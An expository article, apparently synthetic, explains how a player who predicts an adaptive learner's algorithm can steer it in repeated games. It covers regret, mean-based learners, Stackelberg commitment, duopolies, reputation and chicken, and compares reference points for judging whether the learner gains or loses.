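# How Steering an Adaptive Partner in Repeated Games Affects the Partner's Payoff

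## What does it mean to steer a learner, and what counts as a gain or loss?

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice every round, and each player's payoff in a round depends on what all of them do in it. Many players learn, meaning that they adjust their play based on which actions gave them high payoffs before. A player who can predict how a partner learns can steer the partner by choosing actions for their effect on the partner's later play, and may accept a lower payoff now to do so. This player is the steering player (economists and computer scientists also write "optimizer", "leader", "principal" or "shaper"). The partner is the learner, who adjusts to past payoffs without planning around the steering player's influence.

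In a simple case, an auctioneer facing a bidding algorithm can sell cheaply at first, so that high bids build up a good record, and then raise the price. The algorithm keeps bidding high for a while because of that record. Durmann and Kleber (2026), in *Mean-based algorithms*, trace this strategy to a 2018 paper by Mark Braverman and colleagues, and add that in contracting, price competition and some other games, both players may benefit from the same kind of play. Calling a learner "steered" therefore doesn't imply that it gained or lost. That depends on both the outcome and what the outcome is compared with.

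### The game and its landmarks

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell the steering player's payoff comes first:

| | Learner cooperates | Learner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Steering player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Steering player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The players repeat this game for T rounds, and each player's payoffs add up, though the average per round is usually easier to discuss. A player may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action.

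A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, mixed or not, from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. The only one in the single round above is mutual defection, because a player gets more by defecting whether the other cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement that gives each player 2 more, though neither can bring it about alone. Moving from mutual cooperation to the outcome where the steering player gets 5 and the learner gets 0 is not a Pareto improvement, because the learner loses 3.

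A player's security level is the highest payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. Here it is 1, because a player who defects gets at least that. In other games, a player may have to randomise to guarantee its security level.

The Stackelberg outcome, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, is what results when one player commits to its best fixed strategy and the other responds optimally. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, write it as a maximisation. If A holds the steering player's payoffs, B the learner's, x is the steering player's mixed strategy and y the learner's, the steering player solves

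$$\max_{x,\,y}\; x^{T}Ay \quad \text{subject to } y \text{ being a best response to } x \text{ under } B .$$

The Stackelberg value is the highest payoff the steering player can get by committing to a fixed mixture of actions when the learner best responds to it. If the learner has several best responses, the definition picks the one the steering player likes most. The steering player must repeat the same mixture in every round, which rules out conditional rules such as "cooperate for as long as the partner does". Under this restriction, commitment gains the steering player nothing in the prisoner's dilemma. The learner's best response to any mixture is to defect, so the steering player can do no better than defect too, and the Stackelberg value is 1, the payoff from mutual defection.

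Commitment matters more in a variant of rock-paper-scissors from Hartline (2026), *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, a review article. A win is worth 1, a loss −1, and a tie −6 to each player. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players mix evenly, tie a third of the time and average −2. Suppose the steering player instead commits to rock with probability 7/9 and paper with probability 2/9. Paper would normally be the best response to so much rock, but here the risk of a tie lowers its expected payoff to −5/9, the same as that of scissors. If the steering player plays paper slightly more often, scissors becomes the learner's only best response. The steering player then averages about 5/9 and the learner about −5/9. Both do better than in the Nash equilibrium, the steering player by about 23/9 and the learner by about 13/9.

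### Regret

Researchers usually judge a learning rule by its regret, which is the payoff the learner missed by not playing some alternative. Write $a_t$ for the learner's action in round t, $s_t$ for the steering player's, and u for the learner's payoff. External regret sets the learner's play against its best single action:

$$R_{\text{ext}}=\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u(a,s_t)-u(a_t,s_t)\big].$$

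Swap regret allows a finer revision. A rule π names a substitute for each action, and the learner replaces that action wherever it played it:

$$R_{\text{swap}}=\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u(\pi(a_t),s_t)-u(a_t,s_t)\big].$$

A no-regret algorithm is a learning rule whose average external regret, $R_{\text{ext}}/T$, goes to zero against any opponent as the game gets longer. A no-swap-regret algorithm meets the same condition for $R_{\text{swap}}/T$. This condition is harder to meet because replacing every action with one fixed action is only one of the possible swaps.

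The prisoner's dilemma cannot show the difference between the two. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that for a learner with only two actions, having no external regret already means having no swap regret. With three actions the two come apart. The following game adapts one of theirs, with the learner's payoffs tripled and a small bonus for Left set at 1:

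| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 1 | −2, −3 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −3 | −2, 3 | 2, 0 |

Suppose that the steering player plays Top three times and then Bottom twice, while the learner plays Left four times and then Right:

| Round | Steering player | Learner | Learner earns | Left pays | Middle pays | Right pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top | Left | 1 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
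| 2 | Top | Left | 1 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | Top | Left | 1 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | Bottom | Left | −3 | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | Bottom | Right | 0 | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

The learner earned 0 in total. The best single action, Right, would also have earned 0, so external regret is 0. To find swap regret, we check each of the learner's actions separately. It played Left in rounds 1 to 4, and no single replacement would have earned more over those rounds. In round 5, circumstances had changed and the learner switched to Right, which earned 3 less than Middle would have. Replacing Right with Middle and keeping Left gains 3, so swap regret is 3, or 0.6 per round.

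Both formulas hold the steering player's actions fixed, so they leave out how that player would have responded if the learner had acted differently. Against a partner who reacts, this response can matter more than anything the formulas count. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, give this as the reason low regret and high payoff can conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner who always cooperates with a partner who would answer any defection with defection earns 3 per round. Its external regret is still 2 per round, because the formula counts constant defection as earning 5 every time. Two players who both always defect have no regret and earn 1 each per round.

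### Mean-based learners

A no-regret guarantee describes how well a learner has done, but steering the learner requires knowing what it will do next. A mean-based learner is easy to predict because it almost always plays the action with the highest total payoff, where an action's total is what it would have earned if played in every round so far. In the definition that Deng and colleagues use, whenever one action's total trails another's by more than γT, the learner plays the trailing action with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds T grows. Several standard algorithms have mean-based versions, including multiplicative weights (also called exponential weights), follow-the-perturbed-leader and EXP3.

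The five-round history contains the update that matters. After round 4 the totals for Left, Middle and Right stand at 0, −6 and 0. In round 5 the steering player plays Bottom, which adds −3, 3 and 0, and the totals become −3, −3 and 0. Right now leads, so the learner plays Right in round 6. Middle would be the best response if the steering player stays with Bottom, but three rounds of Top have left Middle with a debt that it has not yet paid off. The steering player can do this arithmetic in advance. It knows that Bottom will meet Right in round 6 and pay it 2, and that after that round Middle will have caught up with Right. (The learner in the history was following the same rule all along. Rounds 1 and 5 were ties, which it happened to break towards Left and Right.)

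This learner always plays the current leader, a rule too rigid to be a no-regret algorithm. In a two-action example from Hartline, such a rule earns nothing, while playing either action throughout would have earned about half the maximum. Exponential weights instead plays each action with a probability that grows with the action's total payoff. If payoffs are 0 or 1 and the learning rate is 1, an action's weight doubles each time it would have earned 1. Play then shifts gradually, but over many rounds it still concentrates on whichever action has a clear lead.

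Deng and colleagues represent the learner's cumulative payoffs for each action as a point in space, whose position determines the learner's next action. Another player can control the learner because each of that player's actions moves the point in a known direction. The steering player therefore chooses which regions the point passes through and how long it stays in the profitable ones. Only the differences between the cumulative payoffs matter, so a learner with three actions can be represented by a point moving on a plane.

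A predictable learner does not necessarily do badly. Durmann and Kleber calculate the learner's payoff in the game underlying the three-action example, when the steering player plays Top for the first half of a long game and Bottom for the second. The learner's average payoff approaches zero from below as the game gets longer, and zero is the most that any single action would have earned. They conclude that mean-based learners are more "predictable" than other no-regret learners but not necessarily "exploitable". The steering player averages about 1 per round, although the game's Stackelberg value is 0. Durmann and Kleber also show that mean-based algorithms may or may not be no-regret, by constructing some whose regret grows in proportion to time and proving that a version of EXP3 is both mean-based and no-regret.

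Steering requires information as well as a predictable partner. In the examples so far, the steering player knew the learner's payoffs. Zhang and colleagues prove that steering can fail without this knowledge. They construct two games that a steering player cannot tell apart if it sees only its own payoffs. Whatever method it uses, in one of the two games it will earn less than its Stackelberg value against some no-regret learner, by a constant amount per round. If the steering player knows enough about how the learner updates, such as the update formula and step sizes, it can estimate the learner's payoffs from the learner's behaviour and then steer.

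### Four reference points

To say that steering helped or hurt the learner, one needs a payoff to measure from. Four are in common use, and which of them bears on harm is a matter of dispute. The first is the security level. The second is the learner's payoff in a Nash equilibrium of the single round. The third is what the learner would earn if both players were ordinary learners and nobody steered, and the fourth is the learner's payoff when the other player makes its best fixed commitment. For the learner, in the two games described above, they come to:

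| Reference point | Prisoner's dilemma | Rock-paper-scissors with costly ties |
|---|---|---|
| Security level | 1 | −2 |
| One-shot Nash play | 1 | −2 |
| Two ordinary learners | 1 | −2 or more; 0 if they best-respond in turn |
| Other player's best fixed commitment | 1 | −5/9 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, they coincide. Defecting is better in every round whatever the other player does, so two no-regret learners end up almost always defecting.

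The third reference point, what the learner would have earned against an ordinary learner, is often a range of payoffs. When two players have no external regret, their overall pattern of play is a coarse correlated equilibrium, meaning that neither would gain by always playing one fixed action if the other's play stayed the same. If they also have no swap regret, the pattern is a correlated equilibrium, and neither would gain by replacing every use of one action with another. Both kinds of equilibrium allow the players' actions to be correlated over time, which Nash equilibrium rules out, and a game may have many of them. Brown and colleagues show that the learners' average payoffs must lie between the lowest and highest that these equilibria allow, and that for any given equilibrium, some pair of algorithms with the matching regret guarantees will settle into it. The range can be wide, as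 in rock-paper-scissors with costly ties. If the players take turns best-responding to each other's last move, they cycle through the six combinations without a tie and average 0. If they mix evenly and independently, they average −2. Both patterns are correlated equilibria. Anyone who says that a learner did worse than it would have against an ordinary learner therefore has to specify which ordinary learners or give the whole range.

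The other reference points may also fail to specify a single payoff for the learner. A game may have several Nash equilibria with different payoffs for the learner. The steering player's Stackelberg value can also come with different learner payoffs. In the three-action game, the most the steering player can earn by committing to a strategy is 0, and more than one commitment earns it that amount. If it mixes Top and Bottom evenly, the learner plays Right and earns 0, but if it always plays Top, the learner plays Left and earns 1.

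### Surplus created and surplus transferred

Suppose that a learner in the prisoner's dilemma ends up averaging 2 per round. Measured from mutual defection, where it would earn 1, it has gained 1. Measured from mutual cooperation, where it would earn 3, it has lost 1. Mutual cooperation is none of the four reference points, which all stand at 1 in this game; it comes in as an outcome that the two players could have reached and did not. (A learner that only compares the running totals of its two actions would soon stop cooperating and would not settle at this average. One that adjusts how it responds to the partner's previous move might.)

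The learner's payoff alone also leaves open what the steering player did to the total. Surplus is payoff above the reference point. Steering creates surplus when the sum of the two players' payoffs rises above the sum at the reference point, and it transfers surplus when one player gains what the other loses. An average of 2 for the learner is compatible with quite different mixtures of these. In one case the players cooperate in two thirds of the rounds, and in the remaining third the steering player defects on a cooperating learner. In another they split their rounds evenly between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In each pair of numbers the steering player again comes first:

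| Pattern of play | Average payoffs | Change from mutual defection | Change from mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, with the learner exploited in a third of rounds | 3.67, 2 | +2.67, +1 | +0.67, −1 |
| Half cooperation, half defection | 2, 2 | +1, +1 | −1, −1 |

The first pattern raises the players' combined payoff by 3.67 per round compared with mutual defection, and the learner gets a little over a quarter of that gain. Compared with mutual cooperation, the learner loses 1 per round, but the steering player gains only 0.67, so the combined payoff falls by 0.33. The second pattern transfers nothing between the players under either comparison. It raises their combined payoff by 2 per round compared with mutual defection and lowers it by 2 compared with mutual cooperation.

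Adding the players' payoffs together assumes that they are in the same unit. Tripling the learner's payoffs in the three-action game did not change its incentives, because multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number does not change any best response or equilibrium. It does change the sum, and therefore how much of a steering player's gain appears to be created rather than transferred. The scale does not affect whether the learner is above or below a given reference point.

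## Does the follower gain or lose when the other player commits?

The simplest way to steer a partner is to commit to a fixed strategy, as in the Stackelberg outcome. Economists call the committing player the leader and its partner the follower. The follower knows the commitment from the start, whereas a learning algorithm has to discover it from its payoffs.

Commitment cannot hurt the leader, provided that it can commit to a mixture. It can always commit to the strategy it would have played in a Nash equilibrium, and the follower's part of that equilibrium is then a best response. The follower may have other best responses that the leader likes less, but Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir showed in 2010 how the leader can usually get round this. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2018), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, explain the method and give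 this example, with the leader's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 3, 4 | 2, 3 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players mix evenly and each averages 2.5. If the leader commits to the same mixture tilted very slightly towards Bottom, Left becomes the follower's only best response. The leader then averages almost 3.5 while the follower still gets about 2.5, so the leader gets all the surplus created by commitment.

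The leader can use this trick whenever a small change in its mixture makes the reply it wants strictly better for the follower than any other. Its commitment payoff is then at least as high as its payoff in any Nash or correlated equilibrium. Some ties survive every such change, for instance when two actions always give the follower the same payoff. Even then, the leader can guarantee itself at least its worst Nash payoff. These guarantees can fail if the leader must commit to a single action instead of a mixture. In matching pennies, where one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, a leader who must name heads or tails in advance always loses.

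The follower has a weaker guarantee. It gets at least its security level because it best responds to a strategy it knows. It can get more or less than in Nash play, depending on the game.

### Two duopolies

Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. A firm that produces $q$ while its rival produces $r$ earns $q(12-q-r)$, which is highest at $q=(12-r)/2$. If both choose at the same time, each produces 4, the price is 4, and each firm earns 16.

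Now let one firm commit to an output $q_L$ first. The follower produces $(12-q_L)/2$, which leaves a price of $(12-q_L)/2$, so the leader earns

$$q_L\cdot\frac{12-q_L}{2}.$$

The leader's profit is highest at $q_L=6$. The follower then produces 3 and the price falls to 3. The leader earns 18, a gain of 2, and the follower earns 9, a loss of 7. Most of what the follower loses goes to the firms' customers through the lower price, rather than to the leader. This outcome requires the leader to be committed to producing 6. Once the follower has settled on 3, the leader would earn 20.25 by cutting its output to 4.5, and a follower who expected that would not have settled on 3.

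In the second duopoly the firms choose prices for products that are similar but not identical. Each firm sells 12 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price, again at no cost. A firm that charges $p$ against a rival's price $s$ earns $p(12-2p+s)$, which is highest at $p=3+s/4$. With simultaneous choices both charge 4, sell 8 units and earn 32. If one firm commits to $p_L$, the follower charges $3+p_L/4$, and the leader earns

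$$p_L\left(12-2p_L+3+\frac{p_L}{4}\right)=p_L\left(15-\frac{7p_L}{4}\right).$$

The leader's best price is 30/7, or about 4.29. The follower charges 57/14, or about 4.07. The leader earns 225/7, about 32.1, and the follower earns 3249/98, about 33.2.

| | Nash play | Leader | Follower | Change in combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms choose quantities | 16 each | 18 | 9 | −5 |
| Firms choose prices | 32 each | 32.1 | 33.2 | +1.3 |

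The price leader raises its price so that its rival will raise its own. The rival raises its price by less, so it benefits from the leader's high price while slightly undercutting it. Van Damme and Hurkens (2004), in *Endogenous price leadership*, compare the two roles by asking what would happen if the follower matched the leader's price. In the example above, both firms would then earn about 33.06. By undercutting, the follower earns a little more than that and leaves the leader with less. In Van Damme and Hurkens's linear model, where the firms' costs differ, each firm earns more by following than by leading, and more by leading than by choosing simultaneously. The high-cost firm gains more from following than the low-cost firm does. They compare how risky it is for each firm to wait and conclude that the low-cost firm will end up leading.

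### Why nothing lies in between

In the quantity duopoly the follower earned less than in Nash play, and in the price duopoly it earned more than the leader. *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* (von Stengel, 2010) shows that one of these two outcomes must occur in any symmetric duopoly game that meets two further conditions. The game must have a unique symmetric Nash equilibrium, and the payoff of a player who always best responds must either always rise or always fall as the other player's choice increases. In such games, the follower cannot gain from commitment and still earn less than the leader.

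Let $F(x)$ be what a player earns by best-responding to the other player's choice $x$. Suppose that $F$ rises with $x$ and that best replies change continuously with $x$. At the Nash choice, $F$ equals the Nash payoff, so if the leader commits to less than its Nash choice, the follower earns less than in Nash play.

If the leader commits to some $x$ above its Nash choice, the follower earns more than in Nash play, and it remains to show that it also earns more than the leader. Call the follower's reply $y$. Because the game has only one symmetric equilibrium, $y$ must be below $x$. The leader is playing against $y$, and the most that anyone can earn against $y$ is $F(y)$. Hence

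$$\text{leader's payoff}\;\le\;F(y)\;<\;F(x)=\text{follower's payoff}.$$

In the price duopoly these three numbers are 32.14, 32.29 and 33.15. If $F$ falls with $x$, as in the quantity duopoly, the same argument works with the directions reversed. (If the leader's best commitment is the Nash choice itself, nothing changes for either player.)

This result puts the players in conflict over who leads. As von Stengel (2003) points out in an earlier report with the same title, either both want to move first or both want to move second. In the quantity duopoly, each firm would rather lead. A player's willingness to follow is therefore some evidence that commitment benefits the follower.

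Which case a game falls into depends on how the leader can get a favourable reply. In the quantity duopoly it wants its rival to produce less, and has to produce more to bring that about, which hurts the rival. In the price duopoly it wants a higher price from its rival and has to raise its own, which helps. Rota-Graziosi and Hoffmann (2010), in *Endogenous timing game with non-monotonic reaction functions*, work through the possible combinations for games with unique equilibria in which more of one player's action always helps the other or always hurts it. When the effect has the same sign for both players, the follower's result depends on the slope of its best reply near the Nash equilibrium:

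| | More of the other's action helps | More of the other's action hurts |
|---|---|---|
| **Follower matches an increase** | Prices: follower gains | Military spending by enemies: follower gains |
| **Follower offsets an increase** | Gifts to a public good: follower loses | Quantities: follower loses |

Someone who commits first to a small donation can leave others to make up part of the shortfall. But a country that commits to a smaller army gives its enemy a reason to spend less too, and both gain.

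The two players' replies can also slope in opposite directions, in which case the follower's payoff depends on which player commits. In a contest for a prize, a favourite responds to more effort from the underdog by trying harder, while an underdog responds to more effort from the favourite by trying less. If the underdog leads, it commits to less effort, the favourite also reduces its effort, and both are better off than in Nash play. If the favourite leads, it commits to more effort and the underdog is worse off than in Nash play.

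### Promises and threats in small games

Leonardos and Melolidakis answer this question for games in which each player has two actions and the follower never has more best replies to a leader's strategy than the number of actions that strategy uses. In most of these games, the leader does best by committing to a strategy it also plays in some Nash equilibrium, and the follower earns what it would earn in that equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, the follower may still lose, because the leader chooses among them.

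The exception requires one of the leader's actions to be strictly dominated, meaning that it gives the leader a lower payoff than the other action whatever the follower does. A leader who can commit may still use such an action to change the follower's reply. The leader gains from this if some mixture of its two actions makes the follower indifferent between replies and gives the leader more than its Nash payoff when the follower chooses the reply the leader prefers. The follower then gets less than its own Nash payoff if and only if that payoff was above its security level.

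One of their examples can be read as a game between a seller, who either takes care over its product or does not, and a buyer, who chooses the premium or the basic version. The second table is an entry game, where an established firm sets a low or a high price and another firm decides whether to enter its market. The seller and the established firm are the leaders.

| | Premium | Basic |
|---|---|---|
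| **Careful** | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| **Careless** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

| | Stay out | Enter |
|---|---|---|
| **Low price** | 3, 0 | −1, −1 |
| **High price** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In both games the top row is strictly dominated. Without commitment, the seller is careless, the buyer chooses basic, and both get 0. The buyer's security level is also 0, so commitment cannot make it worse off. If the seller commits to being careful, the buyer chooses premium and both get 2. In the entry game, the established firm sets a high price without commitment, the other firm enters, and each gets 1. The entrant's security level is 0. If the established firm commits to the low price, the entrant stays out and its payoff falls from 1 to 0.

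Neither commitment is the best one the leader can make. The seller needs to be careful only half the time to keep the buyer choosing premium, and it then averages 2.5 while the buyer averages 0.5. The buyer still gains from commitment, but only a quarter of what it gains from a seller who always takes care. A leader that can commit to mixing its actions in exact proportions can therefore be worse for the follower than one that can commit only to a single action. The buyer's 0.5 lies between its Nash payoff and the leader's 2.5, which von Stengel's theorem allows because the game is not symmetric. The established firm can likewise set the low price half the time and average 3.5, while the entrant still gets 0.

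Leonardos and Melolidakis leave open the corresponding conditions for larger games, but they work out the case of the traveller's dilemma. Two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers are equal, both players receive that number. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number receives it plus 2, and the other receives it minus 2. Each wants to name one less than the other, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both to name 2. A leader who commits to 100, 99 or 97 with equal probability can get the follower to name 99, and both average 98⅓. If the leader has to name a single number, its best choice is 100. The follower then names 99, and the leader receives 97 and the follower 101. Here too, being able to mix raises the leader's payoff and lowers the follower's.

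In the prisoner's dilemma, a fixed commitment gains the leader nothing, because the follower prefers to defect whatever mixed strategy the leader commits to. *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game* (2019) calls this kind of leadership "notoriously unsuccessful" in that game.

### Reputation in place of commitment

Few players can bind themselves formally, but a patient player in a repeated game can often get close to the leader's payoff by building a reputation. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved this in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (1989). In their model, one long-lived player meets a series of partners who each play once and have seen all earlier rounds. The partners believe there is a small chance that the long-lived player is a committed type, who always plays the single action an ordinary player would most like to commit to.

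An ordinary player can imitate the committed type. In the entry game, suppose entrants initially think there is a 1% chance that the established firm is the type that always sets the low price. An entrant enters only if it thinks the chance of a low price this round is at most one half. If it then sees a low price, the probability of the committed type at least doubles, by Bayes' rule. After six rounds of entry met by a low price, that probability is at least 64%, and nobody enters again. If the initial probability were one in a million, it would take at most 19 such rounds.

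The number of surprises does not depend on how patient the established firm is, so their cost matters less and less as it becomes more patient. If $k$ is the largest possible number of surprises, $v$ the payoff from commitment to the chosen action, $w$ the worst possible payoff, and a payoff one round later counts $\delta$ times as much, then the long-lived player's average discounted payoff in any Nash equilibrium is at least

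$$\delta^{k}v+(1-\delta^{k})w.$$

For the established firm, $v$ is 3 and $w$ is −1. With $k=6$ and $\delta=0.99$, the bound is about 2.77, compared with a payoff of 1 in Nash equilibrium play of a single round. While the firm imitates the committed type, each entrant who stays out gets 0 instead of 1, and each one who enters gets −1.

In the seller's game, the same imitation gives each buyer 2 once buyers trust the seller. Reputation can therefore help or hurt partners, just as formal commitment can. The theorem guarantees only the long-lived player's payoff. In some equilibria, that player may get its guaranteed payoff without constant imitation, which may change the partners' payoffs.

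The proof assumes that partners care only about the current round. A long-lived partner may avoid its best response because it fears how the other player would react, and so never learn whether that fear was justified. For example, a long-lived buyer might keep choosing basic if it expected the seller to respond to a premium purchase with many rounds of carelessness.

Klaus Schmidt found a class of games in which this fear cannot block the reputation effect. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests* (1993), he considers games where the action one player would most like to commit to holds its partner to the partner's security level, the payoff the partner can guarantee itself. If the partner's patience is fixed and the first player becomes very patient, the first player gets at least about its commitment payoff in every Nash equilibrium.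 The partner may resist for a while in the hope of a better future, but only if it expects the first player to abandon the commitment soon enough to make up for what it loses by resisting. Each time the first player keeps to the commitment instead, the partner considers it more likely to be the committed type. The threat of something worse cannot deter the partner from best responding, because it can always secure the same payoff for itself.

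The entry game meets Schmidt's condition because a low price holds the entrant to 0. A reputation that works this way leaves the partner with little or nothing above its security level. The seller's game does not meet the condition, since a careful seller gives the buyer 2 when the seller could hold the buyer to 0. The quantity duopoly does not meet it either, although the follower loses there. The leader's output of 6 leaves the follower a profit of 9, while an output of 12 would have left it 0.

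## Which outcomes become reachable when one player can steer?

A learner responds to its record of past payoffs, so the steering player has to change that record before the learner's play changes. How long this takes, and who gains from it, depends on the game. In the stag hunt, a hunter can always catch a hare, worth 3, but it takes both hunters to catch a stag, which is worth 4 to each. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can yield or go straight. The steering player's payoff comes first:

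| Stag hunt | Learner hunts stag | Learner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Steering player hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Steering player hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

| Chicken | Learner yields | Learner goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Steering player yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Steering player goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each game has two Nash equilibria in which nobody randomises. In the stag hunt, both players hunt stag or both hunt hare. In chicken, one yields and the other goes straight.

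### Overturning a history

Suppose the steering player has hunted hare for n rounds. Over those rounds, hunting hare would have earned a mean-based learner a total of 3n, and hunting stag would have earned 0, so the learner hunts hare. If the steering player were an ordinary learner with the same totals, both would keep hunting hare.

To change this, the steering player has to hunt stag alone. Each round of this adds 4 to the learner's total for stag and 3 to its total for hare, so the stag total catches up after 3n rounds. The steering player gets 0 instead of 3 in each of those rounds and gives up 9n in total. After that, both hunt stag, and the steering player earns 1 more per round than it did at the start, so it breaks even after another 9n rounds. If n is 10, it hunts alone for 30 rounds and needs another 90 to make up the loss. The learner loses nothing at any stage, since it earns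 3 per round until it switches and 4 afterwards.

Any other no-regret learner has to switch to stag at about the same time or sooner. After the 3n rounds, hunting stag throughout would have earned 12n, the same as the learner earned from hare, and each further round on hare adds 1 to its regret. Some learners switch much sooner. Brown and colleagues point to online gradient descent, which keeps regret low over every stretch of the game, not just the whole game. Such a learner cannot stay on hare for long once the steering player hunts stag, however large n is.

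In chicken, suppose the steering player has yielded for n rounds while the learner went straight. Going straight has earned the learner 4n, and yielding would have earned it 3n. If the steering player now goes straight too, both get 0 per round, whereas the learner would get 1 by yielding. The two totals are therefore equal after n crashes, and the learner starts to yield. The steering player has given up n by then, but it now earns 4 per round instead of 1, so it breaks even after n/3 more rounds. The learner gets 4 less per round during the crashes and 3 less per round afterward than it did at the start. The players' combined payoff returns to 5 per round, so in the long run the steering player gains only what the learner loses.

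Refusing to yield can also lower the combined payoff. Suppose that yielding has a lead in the learner's record because of earlier crashes, and that the steering player is currently yielding as well. Each gets 3, for a total of 6. If the steering player then goes straight for good, the learner keeps yielding, and they get 4 and 1, for a total of 5. (Mutual yielding would not have lasted anyway. Each round of it adds 4 to the learner's total for going straight and only 3 to its total for yielding, so the learner would have gone straight once the lead ran out.)

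In both games, the steering player keeps playing its part of the equilibrium it prefers until the learner plays its part too. With these payoffs, the steering player recovers the payoff it gave up within 4n/3 rounds in the game where the learner loses and within 12n rounds in the game where the learner gains.

### Regret guarantees as constraints

To see everything that steering can reach, and not just these two paths, it helps to ignore the order of play and record only how often each pair of actions occurs. Let $p(s,a)$ be the share of rounds in which the steering player plays $s$ and the learner plays $a$. A regret guarantee then restricts these shares. If $f$ is a rule for revising the learner's actions, having no regret about $f$ means that

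$$\sum_{s,a} p(s,a)\,u(a,s)\;\ge\;\sum_{s,a} p(s,a)\,u(f(a),s).$$

This inequality is linear in the shares. External regret gives one such inequality for each fixed action, and swap regret gives one for each way of replacing one action with another. Together, the inequalities define a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners.

Brown and colleagues call any distribution in this polytope a generalized equilibrium. Each player has its own list of revisions, and in equilibrium neither can raise its average payoff by making a revision on its list while the other's play stays the same. If both lists contain all the fixed actions, these are the coarse correlated equilibria, and if both contain all the replacements, they are the correlated equilibria. The lists can also differ. For example, a steering player who is willing to have regret has an empty list, which adds no constraints.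 A computer can quickly find each player's highest and lowest payoffs in the polytope by linear programming.

In chicken, the constraints are short enough to write out. Call the four shares

- $y$, when both yield,
- $w$, when the steering player goes straight and the learner yields,
- $l$, when the steering player yields and the learner goes straight,
- $c$, when they crash.

If the learner had always gone straight, it would have gained 1 in each round where both players yielded and lost 1 in each round where only the learner yielded, so having no regret requires $w\ge y$. The same comparison with always yielding requires $l\ge c$. If the steering player also has no regret, then $l\ge y$ and $w\ge c$ must hold too.

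| Average per round | Both have no regret | Only the learner has no regret |
|---|---|---|
| Steering player | 1 to 4 | 0.5 to 4 |
| Learner | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
| Combined | 3.33 to 5.33 | 2.5 to 5.5 |

Freeing the steering player only removes constraints, so every outcome that was reachable before remains reachable. In this game, both higher and lower combined payoffs also become reachable. The combined payoff is highest when the learner always yields and the steering player yields half the time. The learner then gets 2 and the steering player gets 3.5. An ordinary learner in the steering player's place would regret not going straight more often. The combined payoff is lowest when the learner always goes straight and the steering player goes straight half the time, which gives the learner 2 and the steering player 0.5.

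In chicken, freeing the steering player does not raise its highest payoff, because 4 is already the most that anyone can get. It does in other games. By searching randomly through games with four actions per player, Brown and colleagues found one in which the steering player's highest average payoffs are:

| | Steering player has the same guarantee | Steering player is free |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner has no swap regret** | 0 | 4/3 |
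| **Learner has no external regret** | 1 | 8/5 |

Their payoff matrices also show the learner's payoffs in the top row. When both players have no swap regret, the learner gets between 2/3 and 2, depending on which equilibrium they reach. When the steering player steers to get 4/3, the learner gets its security level of 2/3.

Brown and colleagues show how a pair of algorithms can reach any point in the polytope while each keeps its regret guarantee against all other opponents. The two algorithms follow a shared schedule, divided into blocks that contain each pair of actions in roughly the right proportion. The blocks get longer, so the rounding errors become negligible. If one player departs from the schedule too often, the other switches permanently to an ordinary algorithm with the required guarantee. The number of departures allowed before the switch is a vanishing fraction of the game,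 so they add almost nothing to the other player's average regret.

A steering player cannot always reach every point against a particular learner. In some games, the polytope for external regret includes outcomes where the learner plays a strictly dominated action. A mean-based learner almost never plays such an action, so the steering player cannot reach those outcomes against it.

### The learner's algorithm as a menu

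In *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) define a learning algorithm's menu as every distribution of joint play that a steering player could bring about against it in a long game, along with all averages of these distributions. The learner fixes the menu by choosing its algorithm, and the steering player then picks the distribution it likes best. In their model, the learner knows its own payoffs when it chooses but not the steering player's.

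The steering player can repeat the same mixed strategy forever, so the learner's menu must contain some reply to each mixed strategy. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that the learner is otherwise free to have any menu that is closed and convex (it contains its boundary and all averages of its items). In chicken, for instance, the menu must contain some reply to a partner who always goes straight, but that reply can be to go straight as well.

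If the learner always goes straight, the steering player gets 1 by yielding and 0 by crashing, so it yields and the learner gets 4. By not adapting, the learner takes over the leader's role. This is risky because the partner may prefer to crash, in which case the learner gets 0, when it could have guaranteed itself 1 by yielding.

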